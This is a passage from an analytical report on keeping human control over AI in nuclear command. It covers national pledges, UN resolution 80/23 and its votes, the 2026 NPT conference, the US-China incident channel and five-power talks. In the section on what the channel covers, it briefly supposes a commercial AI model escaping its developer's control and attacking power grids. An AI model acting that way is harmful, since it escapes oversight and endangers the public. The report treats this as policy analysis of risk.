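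The United States had already made the broader promise when Biden met Xi, so the narrower wording probably reflects what China would accept. Two months earlier, China had attended a summit on military AI in Seoul but declined to endorse a document containing the "informing and executing" phrase. It may have had other objections to that document, which covered much more than nuclear weapons. China has not promised anything specific about AI in early warning, and the sentence from its 2025 white paper is about weapons systems in general.

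The American commitments also differ in scope and legal force. Section 1638 is the only American statement that Congress has put into law, and the part about human action covers only the execution of a president's decision. The promise to keep humans in control of "informing" that decision rests on executive branch documents, which a later administration can replace.

The wording of those documents has also changed. The Biden administration promised a human in the loop for all critical actions. The Trump administration promised one "in all cases" but dropped the reference to critical actions. The new wording could be stricter, because nobody can exempt a step by calling it uncritical, or looser, because one person anywhere in the chain from satellite to president might be enough to satisfy it. The Arms Control Association treats it as a reaffirmation of the old wording, and the change may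 well be only one of phrasing.

Both versions refer to decisions to start and to end nuclear use, but it is unclear whether they cover the decisions in between, many of which Chris McGuire expects AI to make. The word "initiate" could apply to every new strike, which would require a human decision each time, or only to the president's first decision to use nuclear weapons, which would leave later strikes outside the promise.

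### What the pledge restrains

All the statements that mention decisions on nuclear use would rule out a machine that could launch nuclear weapons on its own. Few leaders want such a machine, since it would take away their control over the most important decision they could face. To that extent, the pledge forbids something most governments were not planning to do.

The promise is more useful for restraining a leader who is tempted to automate nuclear decisions to make a threat believable, the tactic that Schwartz and Horowitz tested. A government that has publicly promised human control would have to break its word to make this threat, and would probably have to explain itself to allies and its own officers. North Korea, which has come closest to making such a threat, has not made this promise.

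The pledge is much less clear about a leader who gives permission in advance. Suppose the Soviet Union had built the fully automatic version of Perimeter that its designers considered. The general secretary switches it on during a crisis, and six hours later it detects nuclear explosions and launches the surviving missiles. A person chose to switch the system on, but nobody decided to launch at the time, and none of the statements specifies how long before a launch a human can make the decision. The real Perimeter is less of a problem, because officers had to carry out the launch.

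Definitions could settle such cases, and the Pentagon has had one since 2012. Under that definition, a human is "in the loop" when a weapon needs a human operator to select specific targets and authorise an attack on them. A human "on the loop" supervises a system and can stop it, but the system can act without that person's approval. "Human control" could mean either, and Su and colleagues find that each country understands the phrase in its own way. A program that would launch unless an officer cancelled within sixty seconds might therefore count as under human control in one country but not in another.

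### What it leaves open

AI can influence a nuclear decision without making it. The broader promise covers this influence, but it requires only that people be involved and sets no standard for how well they check the machine. Suppose a warning program misreads one event in a thousand. If officers can see the original sensor readings and correct 90 percent of its mistakes, one false report reaches the president for every 10,000 events. If they see only the program's conclusion and correct 10 percent, nine false reports reach the president, even though the same number of people are involved.

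Su and colleagues report broad agreement among states that humans should keep control of nuclear decisions, but states have yet to define which actions need human oversight. The official statements hardly address the advice that leaders receive, but at least one Chinese expert has considered it. Lu Chuanying, whom Su and colleagues cite, has warned that a lack of transparency in AI-enabled nuclear control systems would complicate decisions and make people doubt the system's output in an emergency.

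The pledge does little about the advice that leaders receive, as the KGB's VRYAN model shows. People ran the model and reported its scores, and the Politburo kept the decision on war. The Soviet Union could therefore have signed any of the statements in the table in 1984 without changing the model or its assumptions. A modern adviser could likewise use a thousand simulated wars to argue to a president for a pre-emptive strike without breaking the pledge, because a person would still weigh the advice and give the order.

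The pledge also would not stop a state from using AI to search for a rival's submarines and mobile launchers. Even if people reviewed every image the software flags, as the broader wording would require, the rival's weapons would be no safer.

A rival also can't check how seriously officers take their role, such as whether a colonel in a warning centre examines a report for four minutes or approves it at a glance. The Arms Control Association wrote in July 2026 that there were no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations, and that the major nuclear-armed states were not actively discussing with each other how to apply and enforce the principle of human control. Researchers have proposed ways to make human control specific enough to test, but no nuclear-armed state has agreed to be bound by them.

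### Russia's objection to undefined terms

Russia has used this vagueness to argue against putting the term "meaningful human control" into international agreements. In a comment on the UN resolution to which Pakistan also replied, it called human control over AI-enabled weapons "an important constraint" and accepted that a person bears responsibility for the decision to use force. But it objected that international law does not clearly define "meaningful human control". It raised the same objection to "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and to technical terms including reliability, traceability and explainability.

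Much of this vocabulary comes from years of diplomatic talks on lethal autonomous weapons, such as drones that choose their own targets. Su and colleagues describe how those talks, which emphasise accountability, judgement and the ability to intervene, shaped the discussion of nuclear weapons. A drone operator may be able to call off an attack, but a missile crew cannot do so after launch, and the people who need to intervene are mostly handling information long before then. Governments would therefore have to work out what control means for nuclear forces in particular.

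Russia is right that the terms are undefined, but its own assurance is no clearer. A "decisive role" for human judgment "in the field of nuclear weapons" could describe almost any arrangement in which the president approves a launch. Russia also prefers to set its own limits on military AI, which makes it hard to agree on the definitions it says are missing.

### The Political Declaration and the military AI summits

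The United States tried to turn the pledge into a wider commitment in February 2023, when it published the first version of its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The declaration listed non-binding principles for other states to endorse and repeated the "informing and executing" promise. The United States removed that promise from the version it reissued in November with the backing of dozens of states. Most of these states have no nuclear weapons, which may partly explain the change. Neither Russia nor China endorsed the declaration.

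The phrase appeared again in the "Blueprint for Action", the closing document of the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, held in Seoul in September 2024. The blueprint described human control over the critical actions before and after a nuclear decision as "especially crucial". The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed it. Pakistan has therefore accepted wording that goes well beyond its own statement about "employment decisions". Like the declaration, the blueprint is not binding and has no means of checking compliance.

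At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the closing document. The United States and China did not sign. Three months later, in its report to the NPT conference, the Trump administration repeated the American promise to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. It seems to have been willing to keep the principle as national policy while avoiding new collective statements about military AI. American votes at the United Nations also fit this interpretation.

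### General Assembly resolution 80/23

Mexico began consultations in July 2025 on the first General Assembly resolution about AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). *Latin America's Long Game* (Anduiza, 2026) presents the region's push to keep AI out of nuclear command systems as part of the tradition that produced its nuclear-weapon-free zone under a 1967 treaty. Argentina, however, voted against the Mexican text. The resolution also stops short of calling for AI to be kept out. It is based on the assumption that some states will integrate AI, and it calls on them to keep people in charge of the resulting systems.

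The UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) as resolution 80/23 on 1 December. Its main paragraph demands that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those with AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. Another paragraph urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming this and stating that their systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". States should also tell relevant forums what they have done, but only voluntarily and without harm to their national security. The remaining paragraphs call for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the following year.

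The resolution describes the danger better than it addresses it. Its preamble warns of "induced distortions in decision-making environments", shorter response times, automation bias and misleading outputs, all ways AI could lead a president to a bad decision while a human stays in control. But the resolution's demand is for human control and oversight, and it doesn't mention testing, independent sensors or time to check a warning.

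States could also disagree about which systems the demand covers. According to Su and colleagues, the American definition of NC3 includes situational awareness, planning, decision-making and the direction of forces. In China the term refers mainly to software and applications for command-and-control systems. A Chinese official might therefore think the resolution does not cover an AI program that analyses satellite images, while an American official might think it does.

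The paragraph on publishing policies has a similar difficulty. The NPT uses "nuclear-weapon State" only for the five countries that tested a weapon before 1967. On a strict reading, the Assembly asked nothing of India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea in that paragraph, although at least two of them have very little warning time.

General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, even when they use the word "demands". Mexico stressed that its text would cost nothing and create no new mechanism or process. That probably helped it win votes, but it also meant that no official would be assigned to ask governments what they had done.

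### Who voted against it, and why

The resolution first went to the First Committee, where all UN members debate disarmament. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* gives the vote there as 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. The vote in the full Assembly was 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic.

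India abstained. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear weapons state either abstained or voted against the text, which means China abstained. If they are also counting Pakistan, then no country with nuclear weapons supported it, although seven of them had endorsed its central idea or soon would.

Russia gave the fullest explanation. In the UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate argued that separating AI from the wider question of strategic stability would be counterproductive, and that states with nuclear weapons should be the main participants in such discussions. He also called the initiative premature because governments share no definition of AI or of human control, and said that any commitments made without shared definitions would be "speculative in nature".

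The demand for definitions is partly justified for the resolution's main paragraph, since a government could interpret it in almost any way and claim to comply. It is a weaker reason to reject the whole text, because the Assembly also called for states to develop "common understandings", which could produce definitions. Russia has a stronger argument about who should take part. Details of warning systems are among a state's most closely guarded secrets, and Moscow is more likely to discuss them with Washington in private than with 192 other governments.

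The best-known American objection was to a different resolution, a broader text on AI in the military domain that the Assembly voted on the same day. That text set up informal exchanges among states in Geneva, and the United States warned that it could lead towards "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes the American vote against the nuclear text as consistent with this outlook, and connects it with President Trump's talk of a race for "global dominance in artificial intelligence". This is a reasonable interpretation, but it is the association's, and the United States did not give it as a reason for that vote.

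The broader resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea opposed both texts. Britain and France opposed only the nuclear one, so they cannot have objected to a UN discussion of military AI. Their vote is odd because the preamble to resolution 80/23 takes note of their promise. The resolution's scope may explain the vote. Britain and France had promised human control over actions "critical" to a nuclear decision, but the Assembly demanded it over the whole command system, which could include a good deal of routine software.

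Ballawar, who used to work for India's foreign ministry, thinks India agreed with the aim but felt the text neglected the security concerns of nuclear-armed states outside the NPT. He says India wants rules that are made through an inclusive process and apply equally to everyone. He also points out that India has long favoured taking nuclear weapons off high alert. Doing so would protect leaders from acting on a faulty warning better than a pledge would, because they would have longer to discover the fault.

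Australia, which supported the resolution, said it sent "an important demand signal" about human control and openness on nuclear policy. It would have liked more on the possible benefits of AI, and it encouraged Mexico to keep talking to the nuclear-armed states because they are responsible for managing the risk. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from an Indian think tank, describes the resolution as a cautious step limited by rivalry and uneven commitments. The vote showed that governments with nuclear weapons were willing to promise human control in their own words but would not vote to let other states define their obligations.

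### The NPT review conference of 2026

The NPT's members met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 for a conference they hold roughly every five years. It gave them another chance to agree on wording, because the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states all attend and a final document needs everyone's consent. The draft final document of 2022 called for more regular dialogue on how emerging technologies affect nuclear risks, according to *The NPT can’t ignore emerging technologies anymore* (Schiff and Ashtakala, 2026). The 2022 conference ended without adopting that draft.

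Concern about AI had grown by the 2025 preparatory meeting, where Thailand warned of "catastrophic escalation" from AI in nuclear command, Brazil argued that it would raise the chance of nuclear use, and Kazakhstan spoke of miscalculation and misuse. Schiff and Ashtakala thought the debate focused too much on such dangers and wanted the 2026 conference to discuss useful applications as well, such as software that helps the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) detect undeclared nuclear material. These might have been easier for the five powers to agree on, but discussing them would not have settled what human control of a warning system requires.

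The conference had more immediate problems. On the first morning, the United States objected to Iran's election as a vice-president of the conference. Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review* (2026) describes a week of accusations over the American and Israeli war on Iran, Russia's war in Ukraine and the growth of China's arsenal, while France confirmed an "upward adjustment" of its own arsenal. Reaching Critical Will campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons and is scathing about all the nuclear powers, but the disputes it describes were real and did not concern AI.

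The conference ended without consensus, as the 2015 and 2022 conferences had. Its members adopted no common position on AI in nuclear command, so the American, Russian and French reports remain separate national statements. Even an agreement would not have covered every nuclear-armed state, because India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the treaty and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

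### The United Nations in autumn 2026

Resolution 80/23 put the use of AI in nuclear command on the agenda of the General Assembly session that opened in September 2026. It is unclear whether states have voted on a second resolution. One could ask governments to report what they have done since the first, or define some of the terms Russia objected to. If it only repeated the demand for human control, the nuclear-armed states would have little reason to change their votes.

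UN officials have become more insistent. In October, Robin Geiss, head of the UN's independent disarmament research institute, told journalists that AI was on course to crowd out human decision-making in warfare, including in the nuclear domain (Global Issues, *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare*, 2026). The same week, ABC News reported that the UN was launching an initiative on military AI in general (*New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, 2026).

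On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons ended a conference in New York by calling for those weapons to be kept under human control. Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026) notes that the nuclear powers did not attend.

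## Talks between governments and between experts: Washington, Beijing, Moscow and the five-power process

Russia told the United Nations that states with nuclear weapons should be the main participants in any discussion of AI in their command systems. Those states already hold talks between officials (which diplomats call Track 1), between outside experts (Track 2), and between mixed groups of both (Track 1.5). The official talks that deal most directly with AI are between Washington and Beijing, but a treasury secretary and a trade negotiator arranged them, and there is no published statement that they cover nuclear forces.

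### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of the technology, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on selling it to them. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before President Biden left office. Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that November, however, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

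The subject came up again when Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credited the visit with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue, and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were less sure how much the newly announced consultation channels would achieve.

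The next step came on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents that affect national security. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges, held during consultations on the economy and trade, as candid and constructive. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted, and that the talks left out export controls on chips. Leaving them out probably made agreement easier, since American restrictions had been China's main complaint in Geneva.

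Xi came to Washington later that week. On 25 September, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that he and Trump had finished their talks without a formal agreement on AI, and argued that the two governments needed to talk regularly. Late that night, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents (*President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China*, 2026).

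### Two accounts of one agreement

*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes both governments' accounts of the September summit, which overlap but differ in wording.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence", or SI | AI |
| Dialogue | A "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November 2026 | The two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and discuss its risks and benefits |
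| Dangers | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The two countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" |
| Human control | In November, Bessent expected talks on "keeping human judgment firmly in command" | "AI must be kept under human control" |

Both governments confirmed the incident channel on 26 September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the Americans presented the dialogue as new, with a deadline, while the Chinese wrote only that the countries "can continue" talking, which would let Beijing postpone a meeting without breaking a promise.

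The choice of name may also cause trouble. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), but the Chinese account still uses the term "AI". The Trump administration seems to use the new term for AI in general, while others usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any person. An official who read it that way could conclude that the channel does not cover an ordinary program that misreads radar signals.

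The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. This received less attention than the AI channel, but it may matter more in a nuclear crisis because it should connect people who command forces.

### What the channel covers and who would answer it

Bessent gave the fullest description on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He was probably thinking mainly of commercial AI, such as chatbots and coding models, because armed forces do not release their early-warning software.

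The public statements neither mention nor exclude nuclear warning, planning or command. A commercial model that escaped its developer's control and attacked power grids in both countries would clearly count as an incident. A fault in China's missile-warning software would be much harder to report, because officers would treat it as a military secret and telling the United States could reveal when Chinese forces were least able to detect an attack.

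The channel for reporting incidents does little to ease the fear that a rival is using AI to build a case for attacking. If a simulation led a president's advisers to favour a first strike, the software would have worked as its designers intended, so there would be no incident to report.

It is also unclear who would answer a message. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent and He can reach their presidents quickly, an advantage over many diplomatic contacts, but neither runs a warning centre. A finance official who received a message about missiles would have to find a general who could act on it.

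Suppose four offices have to approve each message and each office takes ten minutes. A warning that software had raised a false alarm would arrive after 40 minutes, by which time an intercontinental missile would already have landed. A channel that slow could not help a president decide whether an alarm was real, though it could still help with a problem that develops over days, such as malicious code spreading through both countries' networks.

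### What would trigger an alert

Berkowitz also found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what kind of notice each side would give. The governments may disagree about which incidents are serious. Lonergan points out that China judges the risks of AI partly by how they affect the security of the Communist Party's rule. If a foreign model spread banned political material, Beijing might therefore treat it as a serious incident, while Washington might consider it ordinary free speech.

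An unclear threshold for reporting accidents can do harm even when nobody sends a message. Suppose American officials find an unknown AI program inside a military network and think it equally likely that China sent it deliberately or that it spread there from China by accident. If they expect China to report 80 percent of its accidents, and China stays silent, their estimate of the chance that the intrusion was deliberate should rise from 50 to 83 percent. If they expect China to report only 10 percent, it should rise to just 53 percent.

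Silence is therefore most alarming when people expect the channel to work well. If Chinese officials had decided the accident was too small to report, the Americans would draw the wrong conclusion because the two sides defined a reportable incident differently. A written list of reportable incidents would reduce this danger.

An attacker may also send a message falsely claiming that a deliberate intrusion was an accident. If an attacker would do so half the time, and China reports 80 percent of its real accidents, a message calling an intrusion an accident would be true only about 62 percent of the time. Such a message would still be useful, but officials would want technical details they could check, such as which program had spread and how to stop it.

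Lonergan thinks it is more useful to judge the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures. She does not regard them as arms control, since they don't restrain either country's AI, change the balance of power between the two, or include any means of enforcement or verification. As a confidence-building measure, the channel is so far only a promise, because it has no known staff and no known threshold.

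### Trump and Xi in Shenzhen

The next exchange was due by November 2026. Bessent said beforehand that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen, during that month's Asia-Pacific economic summit, would advance the dialogue. The two presidents met there on 19 November and discussed AI, but neither government appears to have announced a session of the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The deadline may have passed without one, or officials may have met privately.

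Trump said afterwards that he and Xi agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

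If Bessent described it correctly, this is broader than the 2024 statement, because it covers conventional as well as nuclear operations. It is also weaker, because a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it. Bessent did not define a "major" operation, and neither his wording nor the 2024 statement covers the analysis that informs the decision.

The claim rests on an American official's account of a private conversation. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) summarises a Chinese report of the same meeting. The summary mentions Taiwan and communication on trade, but not AI. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, since it fits China's earlier statements. But an oral understanding that only one side has described gives officers in both countries nothing to apply.

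The talks did not slow the competition. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including those Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve that lead. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the agreement on human involvement. This may be true of decisions to launch an attack, but a government that fears losing its lead still has a reason to test its AI systems less.

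### The three-way meeting on nuclear weapons

Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi on the same day for the three leaders' first meeting of its kind. It lasted 90 minutes, half an hour longer than planned, according to *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin’s Summit* (Cole, 2026). Trump had spoken of "denuclearization" beforehand and opened the meeting by admitting that nuclear weapons were not easy to give up.

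The first three of the joint declaration's four points cover United Nations reform, fuel supplies and limits on international courts. The fourth reaffirms that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a three-way dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. Only the promise of dialogue was new, because China, Russia, the United States, Britain and France had jointly published the sentence about nuclear war in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

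All three governments made the outcome public. The United States did not release the text at once, but *Белый дом сообщил об итогах встречи Путина, Си и Трампа в Шэньчжэне* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, shows that the White House reported the results the same day. This is an improvement on the September summit, for which readers have to compare two separate accounts.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, published *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026) the day before the meeting. The group listed outcomes that would count as progress and advised readers to keep expectations modest.

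| What the Nuclear Threat Initiative hoped for | What governments announced |
|---|---|
| A promise by all three to keep human control over nuclear use, and senior-level talks on AI and nuclear risk | Nothing in the declaration. Bessent reported an American-Chinese understanding on human involvement, without Russia |
| Regular reviews by each country of the safety of its own nuclear systems, including risks from AI | Nothing in the declaration |
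| Better American-Chinese crisis communication, political and military | An agreement in September to speed up work on military communications |
| American-Chinese talks on giving notice of missile tests | Nothing in the declaration |
| American-Russian and American-Chinese dialogues on strategic stability, covering AI | A three-way dialogue on nuclear risks, with no mention of AI and no timetable |

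Most of these ideas would not have required anyone to give up a weapon, so their absence is more disappointing. But ninety minutes is a short time for three presidents speaking through interpreters, and leaders do not usually settle such details themselves. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the three countries would keep coordinating at working level. If officials meet, they could raise AI as a nuclear risk without new permission from their presidents.

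Putin told reporters that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it. *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (Lotz, 2026) found no immediate concrete breakthrough. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, welcomed the sentence on nuclear war but wanted "action on disarmament diplomacy".

A treaty among the United States, Russia and China remains unlikely. China has always refused to negotiate three-way reductions because it has about 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States have more than 5,000 each. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told Cole that China left Shenzhen without committing to a negotiation it considers unfair. Russia's condition for further progress on nuclear risks is that the United States change its support for Ukraine.

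Talks on AI could avoid part of this dispute, because a rule that officers must see the original sensor readings doesn't depend on how many warheads a country has. But any discussion of AI that tracks submarines or launchers would quickly return to whose weapons would survive an attack.

### The five-power process

The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty also meet as a group in what diplomats call the P5 process. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) describes informal, infrequent discussions since 2010, never between heads of state. Governments sometimes send a deputy minister and sometimes technical experts.

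The most recent known meeting was in New York in the week of 5 October 2026, alongside the UN's annual disarmament debate. Several diplomats confirmed it anonymously to the association and said it was meant to help the five governments better understand one another's nuclear doctrines and forces. None of the five had described what they discussed or decided by the time the association published its account in November.

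France now chairs the process. In April its foreign minister said it would urge the five to discuss ways to reduce strategic risks, an end to producing material for bombs, the treaty banning nuclear tests, and a future framework for strategic stability. AI is not on that list by name, though it could easily come under "strategic risks".

The main advantage of the five-power process is that its participants work on nuclear policy, so they could explain what their governments mean by human control or by a military term that other countries translate differently. In 2015 the five powers published a glossary of nuclear terms, with China leading the work. Adding AI terms to it would begin to address Russia's complaint that nobody has defined them.

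Because the meetings are private, officials can admit uncertainty without the press reporting it. But they normally follow instructions on what to say, and a Russian delegate is unlikely to describe a fault in Russia's warning system to representatives of three NATO members. Reports from the meetings presumably reach ministries, but it is unknown whether any reach a president.

The five-power format also leaves out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. This gap is especially serious for AI, since Pakistan and North Korea may be the most tempted to automate. Because the talks are secret, countries that don't take part learn nothing that might reassure them.

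### Visits to nuclear sites

Washington and Beijing might also let each other's experts visit nuclear sites, according to reports in autumn 2026. US officials told the *Wall Street Journal* on 24 September that the administration had been quietly talking to China about its growing arsenal and about an American allegation that China secretly conducted a nuclear explosion in June 2020. The alleged explosion was equivalent to about 10 tons of TNT, less than a thousandth of the force of the Hiroshima bomb, which is partly why distant instruments might not settle the dispute.

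On 6 October Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported that the Trump administration was pushing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites. According to the Arms Control Association's summary of CNN's report that day, the administration had discussed visits to test sites, and China had proposed visits to nuclear weapons laboratories. Three days later, senior Chinese officials told the association that they had made no such proposal. There is no documented agreement to hold any visits.

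The diplomacy has gone badly. On 8 October Christopher Yeaw, the American official responsible for arms control, repeated the allegation against China at a public event in New York, where several diplomats found his presentation "confrontational". A public accusation makes an invitation to inspect a site harder to accept, because the host may expect the visitors to look for incriminating evidence.

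Visits of this kind would bring together people who understand the equipment and let them report what they had seen instead of what an official had told them. That could be valuable for explosive testing, where a visitor can look for a tunnel or a measuring instrument, but it would be less useful for AI. To learn whether a warning program was running at a command post, a visitor would need access to its computers, and no nuclear power is likely to allow that.

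Visits to laboratories might reveal a little more, because scientists could demonstrate how they test a program with false or missing data. Visitors still could not tell whether the armed forces used the same program. They might gain most from meeting foreign specialists whom they could call if something went wrong.

### Unofficial talks between experts

Participants in Track 2, or unofficial, talks can speak more freely than officials because they do not commit their governments. A retired officer can ask, for example, what would happen if a warning program failed during a crisis over Taiwan, and a foreign counterpart can answer. In March 2024 American and Chinese scholars and former officials, including retired Chinese officers, held informal nuclear talks in Shanghai. The Chinese participants told the Americans they were confident of winning a conventional war over Taiwan without using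 nuclear weapons, a subject Chinese diplomats could not easily have discussed in public.

The American participants could not tell how far that answer reflected official thinking. People close to the Chinese government may know its real plans, but they are often less free to speak and may repeat an agreed position. More independent scholars may not know the plans.

Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026) is part of this kind of exchange. The Washington think tank has run talks on AI and national security with Tsinghua University in Beijing since 2019. In the paper, an American and a Chinese author give their countries' perspectives on steps both governments could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. This subject is closer to the nuclear problem than Bessent's plan to compare tests of commercial models.

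Giving the two perspectives separately lets officials see where the disagreement lies. A joint text would tend to contain only what both authors could accept, which in diplomacy is often a vague phrase. But a published paper can't include secret information, and neither author can commit a military to anything.

Experts could do the most good by working through specific cases. They might ask, for example, whether both sides would say a program is under human control if it launches unless an officer cancels in time, so that they find any disagreement about the term before a crisis. They could also draft the missing list of incidents for the alert channel and let the governments cross out what they would not accept.

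Ideas from these talks reach governments mostly through private briefings and through experts who take government jobs, as Michael Horowitz did at the Pentagon. This process is slow and hard to trace. It also depends on whether the current administration trusts the experts, and former officials from the other party may have little access. In a Track 1.5 meeting, serving officials hear the arguments directly, but their presence makes everyone more careful about what they say.

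### Whether transparency should come before trust

Washington and Beijing also disagree about what talks like these are for. Bessent described the alert system as "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. American officials have long argued that rivals should first show each other what they have and how they operate, so that each can check the other's intentions and trust can develop.

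Chinese officials tend to put trust first. They say that a country's intentions matter more than the details of its weapons, and they regard their promise never to use nuclear weapons first as an important kind of openness. Lonergan quotes a 2021 Chinese position paper warning that military AI could undermine "strategic mutual trust". Chinese officials also make talks depend on the wider relationship. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control consultations with the United States, after a single round, because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

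This order suits the country with the smaller arsenal. If a frank exchange of information helped each side find 100 of the other's warheads, the United States or Russia would have exposed about 2 percent of its stockpile, and China about 17 percent. China has also relied for decades on keeping an attacker unsure whether a first strike would destroy all its nuclear weapons, so secrecy helps protect its ability to retaliate, as submarines do for the United States.

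Openness can reduce a country's fear of attack yet still bring it closer to striking first. Suppose American leaders think there is a 10 percent chance of a Chinese attack and would strike first only if they put the chance above 90 percent. A Chinese disclosure lowers their estimate to 5 percent. If it also reveals where launchers are hidden, an American strike would be more effective, which might lower the threshold to 40 percent. The margin of safety between the estimate and the threshold would then shrink from 80 percentage points to 35.

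The American position also has a good argument behind it. A government can abandon a promise overnight, and other governments can't verify its intentions. If Washington waited to trust Beijing before learning how Chinese warning systems work, it might wait for decades, and planners would assume the worst in the meantime. Some of the most dangerous misunderstandings of 1983 lasted because neither Washington nor Moscow knew what the other believed.

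AI makes the dispute harder because much of the relevant information would have to come from the rival itself. The Stasi had reason to believe its spy at NATO headquarters in 1983 because NATO had not chosen what he would see. But a government demonstrating its own warning software could show visitors a careful version and run a faster one in its command posts, so the visitors need some trust before the demonstration can reassure them.

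The two positions are easier to reconcile if officials separate information that helps an attacker from information that doesn't. Launcher positions and sensor weaknesses would help an attacker. Knowing how many people must approve a warning, and whether they can see the original sensor data, mostly wouldn't, although a rival might still use such details to plan a cyberattack. China could disclose some of these procedures without making its missiles easier to find, and the United States would learn something more specific than another assurance about human control.

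Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could start with the incident channel. Without revealing where any weapons are, they could name the offices that will answer it and the first few kinds of incident that each side must report.

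## Proposed rules for all nuclear-armed states

An incident channel between Washington and Beijing would not cover the other seven nuclear-armed states. Most proposals for wider rules borrow from agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union reached during the Cold War, when each expected the worst of the other. The negotiators wanted to stop an accident or a misunderstanding from starting a war, and the agreements did not reduce anyone's arsenal.

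### What three Cold War agreements achieved

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed about twelve hours to receive and decode one long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, the hotline. It used teleprinters instead of telephones so that translators could check the written text and leaders had time to think. Operators tested it every hour.

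The best evidence that the hotline between Washington and Moscow helped comes from the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why American carrier aircraft were flying towards the scene. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war. Nobody can prove that the message prevented a clash. A hotline is also useless if one side won't talk. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

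The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972, after years of their warships harassing and sometimes colliding with each other. The agreement required captains to keep clear of ships they were shadowing, signal their manoeuvres, and stop simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side. Officers from both navies met every year to review the incidents in private.

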